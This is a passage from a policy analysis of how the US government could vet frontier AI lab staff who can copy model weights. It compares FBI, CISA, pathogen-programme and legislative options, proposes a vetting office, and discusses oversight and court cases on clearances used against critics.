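The FBI also leads counterintelligence inside the United States, so it has the domestic mission that the CIA lacks. Under the Attorney General's 2008 guidelines, its agents can open an "assessment" of a possible threat without evidence against a particular person, if they have an authorised purpose and are not acting solely because of someone's speech, religion or ethnicity. During an assessment, they can search government files and interview people. They need information or an allegation to open a preliminary investigation, and specific facts to open a full one, which allows more intrusive methods.

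If a foreign intelligence officer had begun sending messages to Ruth, the FBI could look into it without her consent and without a classified contract. This kind of counterintelligence inquiry starts with a threat, whereas vetting examines everyone who wants a particular job. Ruth would not fill in a questionnaire and would probably not know about the inquiry. If the FBI found nothing, it would close the file without issuing a favourable decision, so the lab could not assume from hearing nothing that she had passed vetting.

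The FBI and the lab might also want different things. The lab would want to cut off Ruth's access that afternoon. Agents might prefer to leave her in place for several months to identify the officer, find his other contacts and collect evidence for a trial. The FBI has no general duty to tell an employer about an inquiry, and a warning at the wrong moment could ruin it. If the FBI also ran a vetting service, it would have to decide whether to give a suspected spy a "pass" to avoid alerting her.

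Lab staff would also be less likely to disclose awkward facts, such as a cousin in a foreign ministry or a consulting fee they now regret, to the FBI, which might arrest them. A vetting questionnaire works best when people disclose such facts. The problem is manageable, since the FBI has long handled background investigations for some government posts. But those applicants chose to seek a position of public trust, while lab staff applied to work at a software company.

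### Chemical plants and pathogens

Congress has twice solved the legal problem of vetting private employees who could do great harm but have no classified contract. Each time, it split the work among the employer, a regulator and the FBI.

Under the chemical-facility programme that Mitch and colleagues describe, high-risk plants had to check the background of anyone with access to restricted areas. A plant could verify a worker's identity and look for a criminal record, but it could not search the government's terrorist watchlist, which the FBI's Threat Screening Center maintained. GAO's *Chemical Security* explains that Homeland Security regards that search as an inherently governmental function. The plant therefore sent names to CISA, or relied on another federal check that the worker had already passed. Homeland Security did not promise to tell the plant about a match. It could refer the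 match to law enforcement, which might or might not contact the plant.

The RAND study refers to "at least ten" people with suspected terrorist links. In a letter of August 2026, Homeland Security gave a fuller figure of 13 matches among approximately 500,000 people, or about one in 38,000. GAO reports that the programme cost about $500,000 a year, which is roughly a dollar a year for each person it was checking when it ended. At that cost, even a few matches look worthwhile, although neither figure shows whether any of the 13 planned an attack.

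Congress let the programme's authority expire in July 2023, and the checks stopped. CISA officials told GAO they had no explicit authority to restart the programme. They had not formally assessed whether they could run a voluntary one under a 2021 law that requires CISA to help companies identify and reduce threats. In September 2026, GAO recommended that CISA find a way to offer voluntary checks and ask Congress for more authority if needed. Homeland Security refused, citing legal, privacy and resource problems, including the need to give people a way to correct mistakes.

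This refusal matters for the labs because the 2021 law is also the best existing basis for a voluntary CISA check of their staff. CISA may still have the power to run one, and one of its worries, that a voluntary chemical programme might attract far more than the old one's 3,200 plants, would hardly apply to a few AI companies. Even so, the department seems unlikely to volunteer for a harder check when it will not restart a cheap one that it ran for almost eight years and that the chemical industry wants back.

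The rules for dangerous pathogens come closer to what the labs want. Under a 2002 law, a university or company that works with agents such as anthrax or the Ebola virus must submit the names of everyone who will have access to them. The FBI searches criminal, immigration, national security and other databases. It reports to the Department of Health and Human Services or the Department of Agriculture, depending on the pathogen, and that department approves or denies access. The employer learns the decision and must obey it. An approval lasts up to three years, and anyone denied access can appeal.

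Some findings, such as a serious criminal conviction or unlawful drug use, lead to automatic denial. For others, the department can choose whether to deny, including when a law enforcement or intelligence agency reasonably suspects the person of being an agent of a foreign power. This is the risk that a frontier lab most wants the government to check for, and the government can screen a private employee for it without a contract or a clearance.

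The pathogen rules also treat foreigners more sensibly than the clearance system does. They bar citizens of countries that the government lists as sponsors of terrorism, such as Iran, unless they have green cards. They do not bar other foreigners for their nationality alone, so Tomas and Wei could both pass. But neither scheme gives the FBI any authority over AI staff. The pathogen law covers only listed organisms and toxins, and no official can add model weights to the list.

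### What a clean result would miss

A watchlist check would catch a known terrorist who applied to a lab under their real name, but not someone using another person's identity. The journalist Brian Krebs reported that in 2022 a hacker joined InfraGard, an FBI programme for sharing threat information with companies, by applying in the name of a real chief executive. The FBI screens InfraGard's members, but a search of the executive's name would have found nothing wrong. Fingerprints make this harder, but only if the impostor's or the real person's are already on file.

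The most serious gap in a pass-fail check is undisclosed recruitment. Suppose a consultant contacts Ruth online and pays her $500 for a harmless report on trends in AI hiring. The consultant then pays more for a second report and asks for slightly less public information. By the time she realises whom she is working for, she has taken the money. Like DCSA's automated checks, a pass-fail check would find nothing until some record of the contact reached a government database. Even the pathogen scheme's question about foreign agents works only if some agency already suspects her.

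Dickson Yeo, a Singaporean who worked for Chinese intelligence and pleaded guilty in a US court in 2020, used much the same method. He set up a fake consulting company and advertised jobs online, and more than 400 people sent him résumés. According to the court documents, 90 percent of them were US military and government personnel with security clearances. One recruit worked on the F-35 fighter programme and had told him about money problems. The people with clearances had passed much more thorough checks than any CISA would offer a lab.

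Screening still helps, because it forces a foreign service to find people with clean records and hide its contact with them, which takes time. But staff who report odd approaches early would protect a lab better against a recruiter. Nevo recommends clear procedures for lab employees to contact the government when they notice suspicious activity or receive threats. CISA or the FBI could set up those procedures now, because Ruth would be offering information about a stranger and nobody would have to open a file on her.

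### Could CISA sponsor Ruth and Tomas?

The most realistic programme under current law would be voluntary. Staff would consent, the lab would send their names to CISA, and CISA would search the watchlist and ask the FBI about any ties to foreign intelligence.

For its mission, CISA would rely on the 2021 law about helping companies with threats. That law has no citizenship test, so the argument is equally strong for both engineers, but Homeland Security recently declined to use it this way. Consent and a published privacy notice could let CISA tell the lab the result. CISA could search the watchlist itself, but the FBI would have to decide whether anything about foreign intelligence could be shared. No statute or contract would require the lab to act on a "fail".

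If the chemical programme is any guide, CISA could run name searches on a few thousand lab employees for a small fraction of $500,000 a year, as long as its lawyers found an appropriation that covered the work. Judging a possible tie to a foreign intelligence service would take much more effort than matching a name to a list, and CISA is short of the people who would do it.

Nearly 1,000 employees, almost a third of CISA's workforce, have left or lost their jobs since President Trump took office, according to *Lawmakers call for investigation into impact of CISA staffing cuts* (Greig, 2026). That implies a remaining staff of somewhat more than 2,000. The acting director, Nick Andersen, planned to hire about 300 people. *CISA is on the verge of filling hundreds of critical vacancies* (Geller, 2026) reported that by September the agency was preparing to bring in roughly 250 of them to rebuild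 its core teams. They could not start because they were still waiting for their own clearances, according to *CISA has roughly 250 prospective hires awaiting clearance, agency chief says* (DiMolfetta, 2026).

The cuts were deepest in the part of CISA with the most relevant experience. GAO counted 214 people directly supporting chemical security at the end of September 2024 and 52 a year later. Company representatives told GAO that they used to discuss their weaknesses candidly with CISA officials who knew their plants, but no longer knew whom to call. A lab would need to trust CISA at least as much before giving it the names of everyone who can copy the lab's weights. It would have to build that trust while CISA carries out a yearlong review of its services, which DiMolfetta (2026) reported in October in *CISA plans service review, sharper focus on critical infrastructure threats*.

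## A sponsor created by a new law

No existing agency can both investigate Ruth and Tomas over their commercial work and make their lab act on the result. Congress could change that with one statute that gives a sponsor the mission, access to records and money, and sets a rule that binds the labs. Congress has already done something similar for dangerous pathogens. The sponsor could be an existing agency or a new one.

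### RAND's proposed institute

In the RAND study, Mitch and colleagues sketch one version. Congress would restructure CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing center, as an AI Safety and Security Institute that could set mandatory security rules. The institute would stay in Commerce. A five-member board, appointed by the president and confirmed by the Senate, would oversee its major policy and enforcement decisions.

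A lab's duties would depend on how much computing it used to train a model. Above 10²⁶ operations, the lab would have to show that it could stop a sophisticated foreign state from stealing the weights or tampering with them, though it could choose how. Between 10²³ and 10²⁶, it would adopt baseline controls and undergo a yearly audit. Below 10²³, it would register the model and certify its own compliance.

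A lab that failed an audit would get a deadline, such as 30 days to fix a critical failure. If it missed the deadline, the institute could fine it. For the worst violations, the suggested fines start at $10 million and grow by perhaps $5 million a day, up to a limit such as 2 percent of the lab's annual revenue. The institute could also halt the training of new models. Mitch and colleagues rate this approach the highest of their four for security and compliance, and also the most burdensome for industry.

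Mitch and colleagues write very little about staff under this regime. Labs in the top two tiers might have to look for weaknesses in their "personnel practices", systems and suppliers, and then submit a security plan. Inspectors could interview engineers and executives, but only to check whether the lab was following its plan. Mitch and colleagues do not give the institute power to investigate Ruth or to decide whether she may work with the weights. They discuss government vetting in a separate chapter on voluntary collaboration.

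Mandatory security rules strengthen the case for government vetting. A lab that must keep foreign intelligence services away from its weights cannot search the government's files for those services' agents. If the institute fined a lab for hiring a spy whom only the government could have identified, the lab could fairly object.

### Vetting in the current proposals

The most developed bill is the Great American AI Act, a 269-page draft that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released on June 4, 2026, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). They had not formally introduced it when DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) appeared the next day. LawAI considers it the best attempt so far at a federal framework for frontier AI but doubts it will pass soon.

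The draft would write CAISI into law and authorise $100 million a year for it from 2027 to 2029, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office. Developers with more than $500 million in revenue would have to publish a safety framework that covers the cybersecurity of their model weights, and private auditors licensed by CAISI would check whether the developers followed it. The Government Accountability Office would report on whether existing protections for weights are good enough.

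The summary lists no provision for vetting lab employees. The closest provision would require outside fellows who do AI work for federal agencies to certify that they will not perform inherently governmental functions, a requirement unrelated to espionage. The draft would also override, for three years, state laws aimed at AI development, but not laws of general application. California's limits on background checks apply to employers of every kind, so they would probably survive.

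OpenAI published its own proposal two days before the draft came out. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (OpenAI, 2026) says in one line that labs should have "insider-threat protections" for unreleased weights. It leaves those protections to the labs and does not ask the government to vet anyone. Anthropic followed eight days later with a proposal to let the government block the release of models that fail its tests, according to Khan (2026), in a commentary also titled *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*. As Khan presents it, the two companies differ over whether the government may block a model's release, which is a separate question from who may work on one.

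On September 29, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of commitments that Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) describe as voluntary in *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists the subjects as internal controls, audits and board oversight.

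The accord could still affect hiring, because a lab's internal controls could reasonably include screening anyone who can copy its weights. The White House is considering making the accord binding, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (2026). But even a binding duty to screen staff would not give the lab access to the government's files.

The administration's August framework for testing models before release, which is also voluntary, may address vetting lab staff. Goryachev (2026), in *The White House AI Framework Is Voluntary*, reports that it includes "insider-risk requirements", which could apply to lab employees or to the officials who handle the models. The source is a blog post and is weak evidence.

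Congress came closest to addressing vetting in the intelligence act for 2026. ClearanceJobs, a recruitment site for cleared workers, described a provision for an "AI Security Playbook" that would have covered insider threats and clearance decisions as well as cybersecurity, and predicted that clearance policy would be "a central chapter." The section that Congress enacted mentions neither insider threats nor clearance decisions. Under section 6601 of U.S. Congress' *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026* (2025), the NSA must write guidance on defending AI from theft by foreign states, with a focus on cyber risks. Companies may help with the guidance voluntarily.

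A member of Congress who wanted to create a vetting programme would therefore have to write most of it from scratch. The Great American AI Act would be a convenient place for the programme, because it already gives CAISI a legal basis, a budget and the power to charge large developers fees.

### What the statute would have to decide

A vetting statute should first define the jobs it covers, and Congress could borrow the nuclear rules' method for identifying them. Congress would also have to define which models to protect. A revenue test like the one in the Great American AI Act would miss a startup that had trained a powerful model but sold little. RAND's computing test would cover the startup, but it would keep covering a model long after better ones were free to download. Congress could use computing to decide when coverage starts and let the sponsor end it once comparable weights are public.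 The law should also cover people outside the lab, since an administrator at the cloud company that stores the weights may be able to copy them as easily as Ruth can.

Congress must then choose between offering vetting and requiring it. A voluntary programme would be easier to pass, but the labs with the worst security could stay out. Under a mandatory one, a lab would need the sponsor's approval before giving anyone access to the weights. Ruth could still refuse vetting, but she would have to find other work. Because the government would be keeping her from her job, Congress should write the procedure into the statute, so that the sponsor does not repeat the Defense Department's mistake with William Greene.

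The law could let one agency investigate staff and another decide whether to clear them. The pathogen programme already divides the work this way between the FBI and a civilian department. A single agency would be quicker and could keep secret information in one place. But an investigator who has spent months building a case against a staff member is not the best person to judge its strength.

The hardest choice may be the standard of proof. In clearance cases, any real doubt counts against the applicant. That is easier to defend when the government is protecting its own secrets than when it is removing someone from a private job. Congress could instead require the sponsor to show that a serious risk of theft or sabotage is more likely than not. But intelligence is seldom that conclusive, so this standard would let some spies keep their access. It would help if the sponsor could also approve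 someone on the condition that a colleague authorises any copying of the weights. The criteria should also be narrower than those for a clearance, giving great weight to payments from a foreign official, for example, but none to cannabis use at university.

Congress could copy the clearance system and exclude nearly all non-citizens, but the labs would lose many of their best researchers. It could instead bar citizens of certain countries, as the pathogen rules do, or have the sponsor judge each person individually. Individual judgment is fairer and would protect the weights better, since a foreign intelligence service can recruit Americans too. But if the Chinese government lied or refused to help, Wei's file would never be as complete as Ruth's, however honest he was.

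The lab should learn whether a person may use the weights and under what conditions, but it doesn't need to know private details such as an employee's divorce. The sponsor could give its reasons only to the employee, who could then decide whether to share them. The statute would need an exception for emergencies, such as evidence that someone is already copying the weights.

An employee needs a way to challenge a refusal before it ends a career. The Energy Department's hearings are a reasonable model, but they leave the employee unable to answer evidence the government keeps secret. Congress could pay for an advocate with a clearance to read that evidence and argue against it for the employee. Congress should also stop labs from misusing the vetting system. Under the Great American AI Act, a whistleblower who suffered retaliation could get reinstatement and double back pay. A vetting statute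 could treat a false security complaint against a whistleblower as retaliation and offer the same remedies.

Congress should also limit what officials may do with the files. If officials could pass answers to immigration agents or export-control investigators, people like Wei would have good reason to leave things out of the questionnaire. The statute could let officials use the files in prosecutions for espionage, theft of secrets or lying on the form, and forbid most other uses. It should also extend the Privacy Act's protections to visa holders.

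Either taxpayers or the labs must pay for the vetting. The labs benefit directly and most can afford it, and Congress already lets the Nuclear Regulatory Commission charge companies for vetting their workers. But a sponsor funded by fees may become too eager to please the companies that pay them. It would be safer for Congress to set the fee formula in law and pay for the appeal judges itself.

The statute must also say what happens when the sponsor is late with a vetting decision. The same problem arises in OpenAI's plan for testing models, which would let a developer release its model if CAISI missed the deadline. Khan objects that this would make the rule weakest when CAISI was busiest, and suggests a limited extension instead. In vetting, automatic approval would clear a spy whose past was too complicated to check in time, while automatic refusal would let a slow agency stop a research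 team's work. Temporary access under a colleague's supervision would be better than either.

### A design that splits the work

One workable design would put a small vetting office inside RAND's proposed institute, with its own director, who would answer to the Senate-confirmed board. The office would be the sponsor. Its staff would have no part in testing models or enforcing export controls. Congress would name the office among the agencies that can demand police records and add the protection of covered weights to the list of permitted purposes. A case would go through these steps:

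1. The lab lists the jobs that give someone the power to copy the weights or to disable the alarms that would reveal the copying. The office approves the list and asks the lab to remove unnecessary access before it submits any names.
2. Each employee in those jobs fills in a questionnaire about identity, work history, finances and foreign contacts. The form goes straight to the government, and the lab never sees the answers.
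3. The office pays DCSA to collect records and conduct interviews. The FBI and the intelligence agencies search their files for the employee's name and tell the office what they found.
4. An adjudicator in the office has 90 days to approve the employee, approve them with conditions or propose a refusal. If the case takes longer, the employee may work with the weights under a colleague's supervision.
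5. The lab receives the decision and must follow it. The employee receives the reasons and can ask an independent administrative judge for a hearing before a refusal becomes final.
6. After approval, DCSA runs automated record checks until the employee leaves the job. The office then closes the file and deletes it after a fixed period.

DCSA could do its share of the vetting under the Economy Act, because the office would have a mission and money to spend on it. The intelligence agencies would only answer questions about records they already hold, so they would not need to become domestic investigators.

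### Ruth and Tomas in the new system

Suppose the lab finds that 700 people can copy its weights. The office asks why, and the lab cuts the number to 300. Ruth and Tomas stay on the list because their work requires moving the weights between computing clusters.

Ruth writes on her questionnaire that a consulting firm paid her twice last year for short reports on AI hiring. DCSA cannot find the firm at its registered address. The FBI tells the office that the same firm has approached engineers at two other labs, probably on behalf of a foreign intelligence service. Ruth had not known this. She gave the firm nothing confidential and stopped replying when it asked about her lab's security.

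The adjudicator approves her on condition that she report any further contact. The lab learns only that she may continue her work. An ordinary pass-fail search might have found nothing, because the FBI's file was about the firm and did not include Ruth's name. The office could connect her to the firm only because she trusted it enough to answer the questionnaire honestly.

Tomas's case takes longer. DCSA quickly confirms his years in the United States but needs five months to get records from the Czech Republic. After 90 days he receives temporary access, so he can keep training the model as long as a colleague approves any copying of the weights.

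Then an intelligence agency finds an old report from an informant about a 2017 meeting in Prague between a Russian intelligence officer and a Czech engineer with Tomas's name. The adjudicator proposes to refuse him. Tomas receives a summary with the date and place of the meeting but not the informant's identity. His university's records show that he was teaching in the United States that week. The cleared advocate reads the full report and finds no date of birth or photograph in it. The judge concludes that the informant probably meant somebody else, and approves Tomas.

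The system works in this case because Tomas has an alibi. If he had been visiting his parents in Prague that week, the judge would have had to choose between an uncertain report and an honest-sounding denial. Tomas would probably keep his access with conditions under the standard of proof suggested here, but he would lose it under the clearance standard. The more lenient standard risks leaving a spy near the weights, while the clearance standard risks doing a serious injustice to an innocent person, and no procedure can remove that trade-off.

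### Delay, responsibility and cost

The strongest practical objection to a new law is how long it would take to work. Congress would have to pass it, and the office would have to hire people and write rules. Because the rules would bind private companies, the office would ordinarily have to publish drafts and consider public comments. Khan cites a law Congress passed in 2022 requiring infrastructure companies to report serious cyber incidents. Four years later, the government still had not settled which incidents count.

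Khan warns that Congress could override state AI laws before the federal replacement is ready, and a vetting statute could fail in a similar way. If Congress banned unvetted employees from accessing the model weights before the office could handle their cases, the labs would have to lock out their own researchers. The ban should therefore start with the few administrators who have the broadest access and expand as the office gains experience.

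Dividing the work also makes it easier to avoid blame than if a single agency did it all. Suppose an approved employee steals the weights, and an intelligence agency turns out to have withheld a relevant report to protect a source. The agency could say that the decision was not its job. The adjudicator could say that nobody had shown them the report, and DCSA could say that it had completed every check the office ordered.

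Congress could reduce this problem by making the vetting office responsible for every decision and requiring each agency to state in writing which files it searched and whether it withheld anything. That would help investigators find the mistake afterwards. But a civilian official at Commerce still could not force the CIA to hand over a report, so the office would sometimes be responsible for a decision it had made without all the evidence. Congress would have to decide whether a second opinion on each case justifies this drawback of splitting the roles.

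Money is a smaller problem. Khan counts roughly five frontier labs. If each had 300 people in covered jobs, the office would start with 1,500 cases. At $5,000 per investigation, plus the markup that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission charges, the first round would cost about $14.3 million. That is more than ABC News' figure for CAISI's current budget, but only about one-seventh of the yearly sum in the Great American AI Act. The cost would probably be higher, because so many of these employees have lived abroad and the office would need judges and secure rooms even for a small number of appeals.

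Five large labs could pay that between them without much trouble, but a startup might find it harder. Khan describes the audits and tests in OpenAI's plan as a tollbooth that a small company would reach just as it became a serious competitor. Vetting would add to that burden, and waiting months for decisions could hurt a young company more than the fee. Congress could scale the fee to revenue and let a new lab start with a few approved people who control all copying of its weights.

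## How the choice of sponsor changes oversight

A sponsor might hold private files on more than a thousand people who know more about frontier AI than almost anyone in government. Under a binding scheme it could also end their careers, so someone must check that it uses its power properly. That power could also make the labs harder to watch, because much of what the public knows about them comes from current and former employees and outside evaluators, whom the sponsor might be vetting.

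### Who would watch the vetting agency

The table compares who would oversee each sponsor if it vetted Ruth, who works with the weights but has no access to classified information.

| Sponsor | Main committees in Congress | Inspector general | Appeal open to Ruth | What the public would see |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense | Armed Services | Defense | None yet | Clearance decisions without names; total caseloads |
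| Energy | Senate Energy; House Energy and Commerce; Armed Services for nuclear weapons | Energy | None yet | Clearance decisions without names |
| Commerce | Senate Commerce and House Science for CAISI; Senate Banking and House Foreign Affairs for BIS | Commerce | None for vetting | Standards and draft rules, but not licence files |
| Intelligence agencies | Senate and House Intelligence | Separate ones for the CIA, the NSA and the intelligence community | None | Very little |
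| Homeland Security and the FBI | Homeland Security; Judiciary for the FBI | Homeland Security; Justice | Correction of a wrong criminal record | Privacy assessments and audits; almost nothing on counterintelligence |
| New office at Commerce | Probably Senate Commerce and House Science | Commerce, unless Congress creates another | A hearing and then a court, if Congress provides them | Whatever the statute requires |

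Few of the possible sponsors have an appeal process, which is the part of oversight that matters most to an employee being vetted. The Defense and Energy Departments hold hearings and publish many of the decisions, so outsiders can see how their judges treat a foreign relative or an unpaid debt. But those hearings are mainly for people who need clearances, and either department would have to extend them to lab staff.

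Each sponsor has an inspector general, who investigates the agency from inside and reports to both its head and Congress. In January 2025 President Trump removed more than a dozen inspectors general, including those at Defense and Energy. A federal judge ruled in September 2025 that the removals were unlawful but did not reinstate anyone. At Defense, Homeland Security, Justice and the intelligence agencies, a senior official can stop an inspector general's work on certain sensitive subjects, but Congress must be told. The Secretaries of Energy and Commerce have no such power.

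The intelligence committees can read files that most other committees never see, but they work largely in private, and their members disagree about how well they are doing. In the Senate Intelligence Committee's August report, Senator Ron Wyden calls the committee's 2027 bill a "dramatic retreat" from oversight. The bill would end Senate confirmation for the top lawyers at the CIA and the Director of National Intelligence's office, and for the official who would run the proposed counterintelligence office inside Commerce. Five Republican members point out that the bill would also confine intelligence agencies to foreign threats and stop Homeland Security's intelligence office from collecting information on US persons. Those limits would protect Ruth from some kinds of misuse but wouldn't give her anywhere to appeal.

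Congress also lacks good figures on existing vetting. The committee shares the concern the Government Accountability Office raised in December 2025 that the Director's office collects unreliable data on how long clearances take and how many investigations agencies complete.

A civilian sponsor would probably publish more, though recent experience is discouraging. In June, President Trump told a group led by the NSA to develop a voluntary process for reviewing new models before release. De Mooy (2026) writes in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* that the White House intends to keep that process secret, and that the administration reportedly told CAISI, a civilian center, to stop publishing its assessments. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, complained that a rulebook for protecting the public doesn't work if only tech companies can read it, according to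 Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026).

De Mooy would keep technical findings classified but publish the criteria for review and yearly counts of the results. A vetting office could similarly publish how many people it had approved, refused and kept waiting. Because it would cover perhaps 1,500 people at five labs, it would have to group the figures so that nobody could work out who had been refused.

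A programme run under NSPM-11 would rely heavily on agencies supervising themselves. In Nguyen and Horowitz's *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right*, Nguyen, a former NSA official, explains that the memorandum brings AI testing in-house and leaves accountability with agency heads and commanders. Horowitz, who worked at the Pentagon, thinks this works only if those officials respect outside checks. In *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), the privacy group EPIC objects that the president replaced a Biden memorandum that came with a detailed framework for protecting rights, and that the new one refers to the privacy and civil liberties of "American citizens", although noncitizens like Tomas have legal protection too.

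### What Egan decided

If an agency refused to let Ruth work with the weights and she sued, its lawyers would cite the U.S. Supreme Court's *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988). Thomas Egan was a labourer at a Navy base in Washington State that refits nuclear submarines. In 1983 the Navy refused him a clearance because of convictions for assault and illegal gun possession, two earlier gun convictions that he had left off his application, and past drinking problems. He replied that he had already been punished for his crimes and had not had a problem with alcohol for three years. The Navy upheld its decision and then dismissed him, since every job at the base was sensitive.

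Egan appealed to the Merit Systems Protection Board, which reviews the dismissal of federal employees. The Supreme Court ruled 5–3 that the Board could not examine the Navy's reasons for refusing the clearance. The majority reasoned that a clearance decision is a prediction about whether someone might give away secrets, and that people with expertise in protecting classified information should make it. The president's power to control that information comes from the Constitution.

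The majority also saw a conflict between two standards of proof. Doubts count against the applicant in a clearance decision, but the Board would have asked the Navy to show that its case was more likely right than wrong. The Board could still check whether Egan's job required a clearance and whether the Navy had followed the proper procedure.

Justice White, dissenting, thought Congress had promised dismissed employees a hearing and found the ruling hard to reconcile with *Greene v. McElroy*. Government lawyers have since relied on *Egan* in disputes about much more than the Board's powers. Fisher (2009) argues in *Judicial Interpretations of Egan*, a study for the Law Library of Congress, that the case was originally about how to read a statute and that officials cite it to support broad presidential powers the Court didn't have to rule on.

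### Does Egan cover someone who sees no secrets?

The majority's reasons mostly don't apply to Ruth. The weights belong to her lab, the government has not classified them, and the Constitution does not make the president responsible for choosing a private company's engineers.

The government's one useful precedent would be *Kaplan v. Conyers* (2013), in which a federal appeals court applied *Egan* to two employees in "sensitive" Defense Department jobs that involved no classified information. One was an accounting technician and the other worked at a military grocery store. A lawyer could argue that predicting whether Ruth will sell the weights takes at least as much expertise as deciding whether to trust the grocery store employee. But both employees worked for the government. Extending *Egan* to Ruth, who doesn't, would be a much bigger step, and a court probably shouldn't take it unless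 Congress says so.

Without *Egan*, Ruth could challenge a binding refusal under the Administrative Procedure Act, the law that governs most federal agencies' decisions. A judge would ask whether the agency had followed the law, considered the evidence and given a sensible explanation. The judge might still defer heavily to the agency on national security. The D.C. Circuit did so in September when it upheld one of the Pentagon's designations of Anthropic, though that case did not involve clearances.

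Oversight would therefore depend more on the kind of decision than on which department made it. If the Pentagon gave Ruth's lab a classified contract to make her eligible for a clearance, *Egan*'s limits on review would apply to her clearance decision. The same would happen if the NSA required clearances for code-breaking research. A civilian sponsor's decisions under a statute could be open to full review, because the *Egan* majority left room for Congress to provide it.

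An advisory scheme might leave Ruth worst off in court, because if the agency only warned the lab and the lab moved her, a judge might find no government decision to review. Keeping the findings advisory protects the agency from the problem in *Greene*, but it can also leave a bad warning unreviewed. Ruth would have a better case if an official had pressured the lab to punish her for her opinions. In *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024), the Supreme Court held that officials may not coerce private companies into punishing speech on their behalf.

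### How vetting could silence a critic

Suppose Ruth tells a journalist that she believes her lab is about to release a model with a dangerous flaw. Today the lab can fire her and perhaps sue her for breaking a confidentiality agreement, but another lab can hire her. Under mandatory national vetting, a single refusal by the vetting agency would bar her from working at any frontier lab.

The sponsoring agency could deter a lab employee from speaking out in an article without threatening her. She would know that it can reopen her case and has records of her debts and foreign friends. If it suspended her a month after the article appeared, she might never learn whether the article was the reason. She might therefore say nothing, and Congress and the courts would have no agency decision to investigate.

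The lab could also start the process. Its security team would have to report suspicious behaviour, and an employee who copies documents for a journalist can look much like one who copies them for a spy, so a security officer might report Ruth without wanting to punish her.

The risk varies with the sponsor's other interests. The Pentagon buys the labs' models, so a researcher who opposes autonomous weapons would have reason to worry about how it might use her file. An intelligence agency could most easily keep the reasons for its vetting decisions secret. A civilian department may be less sensitive about weapons but protective of an industry it promotes.

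In 1954 the Atomic Energy Commission, a civilian agency that sponsored nuclear scientists' clearances, refused to restore Robert Oppenheimer's clearance after a hearing board had counted his lack of enthusiasm for the hydrogen bomb against him. The Energy Department vacated the decision in 2022, 55 years after his death, because the process had been flawed.

### Krebs and SentinelOne

A more recent case shows how an employer can suffer for one person's speech. Chris Krebs ran CISA during the 2020 election. President Trump fired him that year after he said the vote had no technological problems, according to The Record's *Trump orders probe of former CISA Director Chris Krebs over alleged censorship* (2025). By April 2025 Krebs was a senior executive at SentinelOne, a cybersecurity company.

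On April 9, in the White House's *Addressing Risks from Chris Krebs and Government Censorship*, the president ordered agencies to revoke any clearance Krebs held. He accused Krebs of censoring conservatives and falsely denying that the election was "rigged and stolen". He also ordered them to suspend clearances held by people at "entities associated with Krebs, including SentinelOne", while they reviewed whether those clearances served the national interest. A similar order about Miles Taylor, a former Homeland Security official, covered clearances at the University of Pennsylvania, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025).

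SentinelOne's other employees lost access because they worked with Chris Krebs, though the president had not accused them of anything. In a statement quoted in Zero Day's *Trump Signs Memorandum Revoking Security Clearance of Former CISA Director Chris Krebs* (2025), the company said that fewer than ten of them held clearances and promised to cooperate with any review. Krebs resigned a week later, saying that the fight was his and not the company's.

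His resignation shows the position such an order puts a company in, though it doesn't prove that SentinelOne pushed him out. SentinelOne could keep selling software with ten fewer clearances, but if a sponsor suspended all 300 people who could handle a frontier lab's weights, the lab might have to stop training models that day. Its executives would have a much stronger reason to push out anyone who had angered the president, or not to hire them.

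President Trump was using his authority over classified information, however, and he would need another source of power to suspend approvals for work with a lab's own weights. A statute that allowed suspensions only for individual security reasons would make a blanket order plainly illegal. A sponsor that relied on clearances, as a military or intelligence agency probably would, could not offer the same protection to the lab staff it vetted.

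### What the courts have said since

Mark Zaid, a lawyer, represented the whistleblower whose complaint led to President Trump's first impeachment. In March 2025 Trump ordered agencies to revoke Zaid's security clearance, and the order also targeted 14 other people, according to PBS News' *Judge blocks Trump effort to strip security clearance from attorney*. No agency assessed whether Zaid was a security risk.

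That December, in *Zaid v. Executive Office of the President* (2025), Judge Amir Ali of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia blocked the revocation. Ali accepted that courts may not second-guess an agency's judgment about whether a person can be trusted with secrets. But courts may examine how an agency acts, and in this case no one had made an individual judgment about Zaid. Ali found that the only reason for the revocation was Zaid's work for clients opposed to the government, and that it therefore probably violated the First Amendment and Zaid's right to due process.

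Four other judges on Ali's court, the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, had already blocked the use of clearances to punish law firms, in cases such as *Perkins Coie LLP v. U.S. Department of Justice* (2025). Ali also relied on an older appeals ruling that let an employee sue on the claim that an FBI colleague had knowingly supplied false information to trigger a security review. That precedent might help Ruth if an official lied about her.

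Because of the distinction between how an agency decides and what it decides, a careful official can easily avoid a ruling like Ali's by conducting an individual review and writing down a security reason. After that ruling, the government said it would restore Zaid's clearance but left open revoking it again for new reasons (Foretek, 2026, *DOJ To Appeal Reinstatement Of Clearance For Mark Zaid*).

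A senior Energy Department official can cancel a clearance hearing on national security grounds, which weakens the advantage that the department's hearing rules seem to give it over other sponsors. In 2008, the department revoked the clearance of Abdel Moniem El-Ganayni after cancelling his hearing in this way. He was an Egyptian-born physicist at a nuclear laboratory near Pittsburgh who had criticised the Iraq war and the FBI's treatment of Muslims. In *El-Ganayni v. U.S. Department of Energy* (2010), a federal appeals court rejected his retaliation claim because judging it would have meant examining the department's security reasons.

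Zaid also had unusually good evidence. The president had publicly called him a "sleazeball", and the Director of National Intelligence at the time agreed in an interview that the revocations had been "fun". An unknown engineer facing a discreet official would have no such evidence. Even with it, Zaid waited nine months for the ruling, which would be a long time for an AI engineer to be out of work.

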